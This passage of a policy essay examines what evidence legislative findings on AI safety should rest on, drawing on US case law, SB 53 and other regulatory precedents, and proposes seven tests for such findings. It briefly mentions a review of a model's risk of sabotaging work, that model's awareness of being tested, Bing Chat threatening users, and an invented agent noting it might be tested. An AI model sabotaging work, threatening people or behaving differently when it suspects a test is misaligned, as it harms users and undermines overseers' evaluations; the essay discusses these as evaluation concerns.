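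In March 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging work done with it. METR came closer to Anthropic's view, agreeing that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also criticised parts of the analysis and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence. METR mostly checked Anthropic's argument rather than repeating its experiments, so its agreement counts for less than independent results would. Anthropic invited both reviews, and under the laws of California and New York it could have released the model without either.

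## What evidence an AI finding should rest on

A legislature would probably break no law by declaring frontier models safe based on developers' own tests. American courts let legislators say almost anything in a finding, so legislators would have to set any higher standard themselves.

### What courts require

Under rational-basis review, judges uphold an ordinary economic law if anyone could imagine a sensible reason for it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that exempted some small cable television systems from local licensing but not others. A lower court had ordered the FCC, the agency in charge, to supply facts that justified the distinction. The FCC said it was "unaware of any desirable policy" that would justify it, apart from a reason one judge had already suggested. The justices upheld the law anyway, partly on reasons they had worked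 out themselves, and added that those reasons might be mistaken. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the test "tantamount to no review at all".

The U.S. Supreme Court also held that a legislative choice "is not subject to courtroom factfinding" and that legislators need not give reasons for it. A state might declare customer-service chatbots harmless and exempt them from a testing law. A company that still had to test its products would probably lose a challenge to the exemption even if it proved the declaration false, because judges could assume that the state wanted to spare small firms the expense.

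Judges examine the evidence for a law more closely when it restricts a constitutional right. In 1992 Congress required most cable companies to set aside up to a third of their channels for local broadcasters, after finding that many stations would otherwise fail. Cable companies sued, saying the law interfered with their freedom of speech. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back in 1994 for more evidence. Eighteen months later the record ran to tens of thousands of pages, and in 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. It asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and said it applied this test less strictly to Congress than to an agency.

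In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, the dissenters complained that Congress had relied on evidence from the broadcasters, who stood to gain. Justice O'Connor wrote in her dissent that judges have "an independent duty" to ask whether findings are reasonable. The majority replied that legislatures naturally hear from the people a law affects most. It also noted that the cable companies had testified too, and that much of the broadcasters' testimony cited independent sources. A court might review the evidence for an AI disclosure rule in a similar way if a developer challenged the rule as compelled speech.

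In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), judges checked the findings Congress had made when it banned one method of abortion. The findings said that no medical school taught the method and that doctors agreed it was never necessary, but evidence at trial contradicted both claims. The government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to uphold the ban on the findings alone. The majority refused to treat them as decisive but still upheld the ban, five votes to four, because doctors disagreed and legislatures have wide discretion when the science is uncertain. The dissent quoted a trial judge's observation that none of the six physicians who testified to Congress had ever performed the procedure. The Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but the case still shows that a law can survive after judges conclude that some of its findings are wrong.

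A U.S. agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The Supreme Court applied this standard in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 NHTSA had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. By 1981 the companies planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could detach most of the belts. NHTSA concluded that the rule might save few lives and withdrew it. The Court found the withdrawal arbitrary because NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags alone.

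| What the government did | What it has to show in court |
| --- | --- |
| Passed an ordinary economic law | Nothing, if judges can imagine a reason |
| Passed a law that restricts speech, as in *Turner* | Reasonable inferences from substantial evidence |
| Passed a law that restricts another constitutional right, as in *Gonzales* | Judges may check the facts themselves, but uncertainty can favour the law |
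| Issued or withdrew an agency rule, as in *State Farm* | That it examined the data and explained its choice |
| Closed an investigation | Usually nothing |

The last row covers the Autosteer figure. Since a 1985 ruling, courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so nobody could have used *State Farm* to challenge NHTSA's arithmetic.

Even agencies' duty to give reasons for their decisions may weaken. Since 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington has required agencies to publish the studies behind a proposed rule in time for public comment. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, quotes a 2008 opinion in which Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that this requirement "cannot be squared with the text" of the governing statute. Pierce thinks the Supreme Court could use the same reasoning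 to overrule *State Farm*, and hopes it will not. As recently as 2025, the justices relied on a closely related duty to explain changes of policy. He adds that it is unclear whether either duty binds the president, who has made much of federal AI policy by executive order.

### Whether demanding evidence delays action

A high standard of evidence can also protect a bad status quo. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting for proof of AI's harms can make that proof harder to get. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

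The evidence now available is probably biased towards reassurance, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they are more likely to count crude slurs in a model's output than to detect a subtle tendency to describe one group less favourably. A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. By the usual 95 percent standard, nine successes in nine flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

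Casper and his colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to impose reporting duties sooner, because the reports supply the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, reports on use after release, and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union fully met nine of these goals and the United States met one. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted several of the rest.

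This argument is persuasive for rules that only require a company to report. It is weaker where officials must act on the paperwork before a product goes on sale, as the long waits for FDA petitions and EPA chemical reviews show. A register can also mislead, as the TSCA Inventory did.

Casper and his colleagues aim much of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers that asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. They call its proposals vague and point out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Rishi Bommasani, its first author, then became a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure, legal protection for outside evaluators and incident reporting. There is now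 little disagreement about those measures, but there is still a dispute over how much must be proved before a government restricts a model. The 2024 article's high standard should surely also apply to a declaration that no restriction is needed, since that is a commitment too.

The California report also gives a reason to demand developers' internal evidence rather than dismiss it. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. A company's internal data may be better than anyone else's, and the distortion may come only when the company decides what to tell people. The report warns that readers may take pre-release tests as "safety assurances", and it cites an index on which leading developers scored an average of 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release, which is where exposure data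 would come from.

Re-evaluating pesticides as science changes helps less when manufacturers supply most of the studies, as with glyphosate. This makes American pesticide regulation, which the report praises for such re-evaluation, a less convincing success story.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains how California could carry out SB 53 and check what companies disclose. The report acknowledges that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work. It predicts that California's first choices, such as how detailed a company's framework must be, will shape the state's handling of AI risks for years. It also discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California report, has since joined Anthropic, and that an adviser has joined OpenAI.

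So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that without compulsory outside checks the state can enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on evaluators. CIO Dive reports that one sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. These bills should make good evaluators easier to find. But the evaluators will face the same limit as Illinois's auditors, because a developer complies with SB 53 mostly by following its own framework. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) predicts that the main duties will fall on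 only five companies, so a small team of officials could read every framework closely.

### Seven tests

The earlier cases suggest seven tests for any official statement that a product is safe.

1. **The finding names its source.** It says who produced the evidence, who paid for it and where to read it. Developer evidence can pass, provided that readers can see whose it is.
2. **Outsiders can rerun the analysis.** They need the data and the method as well as the result. If publication would be dangerous, as with details of a biological attack, a body that the developer did not choose should be able to repeat the work on the confidential files.
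3. **The claim covers only the product version, use and period studied.** In 1926 the government could truthfully say that doctors had found no decisive sign of lead poisoning in 77 men who drove on leaded petrol. "Leaded petrol is safe" was a different claim.
4. **The finding states its uncertainty.** When a study finds no harm, this means giving the highest rate of harm that the study could have missed, and naming the harms that nobody looked for.
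5. **The finding expires, or a set event forces a review.** The event might be a new version of the product or a given number of injuries. Legislators who disagree about how likely the event is can still agree in advance on what should follow it.
6. **Somebody has a duty to keep collecting data.** The law names the body, pays for the work and lets it demand exposure data as well as reports of harm.
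7. **No immunity or preemption rests on developer evidence alone.** If a finding blocks lawsuits or displaces state rules, outsiders must first have checked the evidence for it.

A finding is more likely to be right when it passes if its drafters name the source, let others rerun the tests, limit the claim and state the uncertainty. An expiry date, continued data collection and the ban on immunity matter if the finding turns out to be wrong.

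An expiry date on a safety finding does little without new data. Congress extended the EPA's chemical fees by a few weeks in 2026, and a legislature could renew a safety finding just as casually if nobody had learned anything since the last vote. After a finding expires, the law should treat the product's safety as unestablished, without implying that the product is dangerous.

### The tests applied to five earlier cases

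| Test | 1926 lead report | TSCA Inventory | 510(k) chain | 2000 glyphosate review | 2017 Autosteer figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names its source | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Outsiders can rerun it | Mostly | No | Rarely | No | Not until November 2018 |
| Limited to what was studied | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| States its uncertainty | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Expires or has a review trigger | No | No | No | No | No |
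| Duty to keep collecting data | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| No legal shield on developer evidence alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. The TSCA Inventory made no claim about safety, so "no" means only that the reassurance people took from it had no basis. A 510(k) file names the older device but often not the evidence for that device's safety. Device makers must report injuries to FDA, but usually not how many patients have the device, so that chain gets a "partly" for data collection. The glyphosate review disclosed only part of Monsanto's role.

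The 1926 report does best, but the longest delay followed it. Its careful wording and request for more research did little good because nobody had a duty to do the research.

The legal-shield test looks useless here because all five cases pass it. The argument for the test comes from *Riegel* and *Durnell*, in which official approvals based mostly on company evidence blocked lawsuits. According to the California report, weak federal rules on cigarettes similarly displaced stronger state efforts.

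These tests come from the same cases, so it is no surprise that they fit. Two other findings would have failed most of the tests and did little damage. FDA took cyclamate off its list of safe ingredients within days of a bad study, and California's 2012 declaration about self-driving cars did not stop officials from suspending Cruise. A finding that fails the tests may therefore be harmless, or even correct. But if it is wrong, people will discover the error later and with more difficulty.

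Legislatures can meet this standard. The insurance institute's study of Waymo already stated its sources and limits, and a legislature could have based a finding on it by adding a review date and a duty to publish mileage.

### An invented finding, rewritten

Suppose a bill to let state offices use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, began with this invented sentence:

> Leading AI agents have undergone extensive testing and do not take harmful actions that their users have not authorised.

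It names no source, version or period, and "do not" claims certainty. An invented version that passes all seven tests might read:

> From March to May 2027, the State University Testing Laboratory ran 3,000 simulated office tasks on version 2.1 of Agent A. The state paid for the tests, and the developer supplied the agent but had no say in the results. The laboratory saw no unauthorised payments or file deletions. In 600 tasks the agent mentioned that it might be in a test. Based on the other 2,400, the true rate of these unauthorised actions could be as high as 1 in 800. The laboratory did not test other versions or uses, or whether the agent would help with weapons or cyberattacks. It has published its tasks, scoring and results, except for 300 tasks that it keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them. The State Auditor may rerun those 300 tasks. Each office that uses the agent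 shall report every month how many tasks it ran and how many unauthorised actions it found. The Department of Technology shall publish both numbers and receive $2 million a year for this work. This finding expires on 1 January 2029, or earlier if the developer replaces version 2.1 or if offices report more than 1 unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks in any month. It does not limit anyone's right to sue or override local law, and it is not evidence in court that the agent is safe.

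The figure of 1 in 800 comes from the rule used earlier for self-driving cars, 3 divided by the number of uneventful trials. It is not very reassuring, and legislators who saw it might start with low-risk tasks. If state offices monitored 200,000 tasks in the first month and found no unauthorised action, the highest plausible rate would fall to about 1 in 67,000, provided that staff would have noticed one. As the user, the state would not depend on the developer for exposure data.

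This version is long, and it could lapse within months if the developer updated the agent quickly. A statute is probably the wrong place for such detail about a product that changes so fast. Legislators could instead order an agency to keep a public record of test results in this form and update it for each version. They could also omit the finding, since a law that lets offices buy software doesn't need to declare the software safe, and under *Beach* the courts will not require it to.

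### The cost of waiting

Critics of strict evidence rules argue that delay kills people too. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled this for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over 30 years. This was because more people would use safer cars sooner, and the cars would improve with experience.

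The model assumes that self-driving cars are 10 percent safer. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10 percent safer, they would prevent about 400 of those deaths. If they were 10 percent more dangerous, they would cause about 400 more. Someone has to find out which is true, and doing that using deaths alone would take about 22 billion miles of driving. Police-reported crashes are much more common, so about 60 million miles might be enough, roughly as far as Waymo's driverless cars had driven by early 2025.

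Nobody can drive 60 million miles on public roads without permission to use them. This supports early, limited release with compulsory reporting of crashes and mileage, but not an early declaration of safety. The RAND result would still hold if a government allowed a product on sale while saying that it doesn't yet know how safe the product is.

The two are harder to separate where a company needs an official finding before it can sell a product, as with medicines. Since 1962, American law has required proof that a new drug works. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and called the American delay a "drug lag". One of his examples was practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, which he thought could save 10,000 American lives a year. Britain withdrew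 it from general use in the mid-1970s after it damaged some patients' eyes and caused serious abdominal disease. Other drugs in the same family proved safe and valuable, so Wardell was right that delay did harm, but practolol also showed why regulators hesitate.

In 1992 the United States adopted a compromise that lets FDA give accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions on early signs of benefit, if the company runs a confirming trial afterwards. This resembles a finding with a review trigger and a duty to collect data. It has sped up treatments for HIV and cancer, but correction can be slow. FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirming trial failed in 2019, but FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. An automatic expiry date might have removed the drug sooner, because the company would have had to argue for keeping it instead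 of FDA having to argue for removing it.

### Early evidence, politics and findings of danger

Sometimes no useful independent evidence exists before release, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4.6. Legislators can still pass an accurate finding by attributing the claim: "The developer reports that its tests found no dangerous capability, and nobody else has repeated them." This wording informs readers of the claim without presenting it as the state's own judgement. Developers can help by releasing their data and analysis in full.

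The tests apply only to statements about safety that evidence could show to be false. Many findings are political statements that nobody expects to be science, such as a finding that California should lead the world in AI, which no data could refute. Even for safety findings, legislators bargain over wording, and it is hard to win colleagues' support for a paragraph with error margins. But companies quote such statements, as Tesla quoted NHTSA's 40 percent figure, and their readers rarely know how the wording came about. Careful findings also benefit legislators, since in a case like *Turner* a well-supported finding can keep a court from striking down their law.

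The tests should apply as strictly to findings of danger as to findings of safety. The false statements in *Gonzales* supported a ban. In *State Farm*, the justices held that an agency must meet the same standard to justify a rule change whether the change adds or removes protection. SB 53's statement that "there is concern" about catastrophic risks is modest enough to be accurate, but it gives no version, date or estimate.

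Developers' own reports could supply some of this evidence. The California report quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and notes that Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because the company could not rule out needing them. Such admissions deserve more weight than reassurances because they usually work against the company's interest, though a company may also gain from making its product sound powerful.

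A legislature can allow AI products to be sold and require incident reports without first deciding whether AI is safe or dangerous. If it does find a product dangerous, that finding needs a review date too, as the long American ban on cyclamate suggests.
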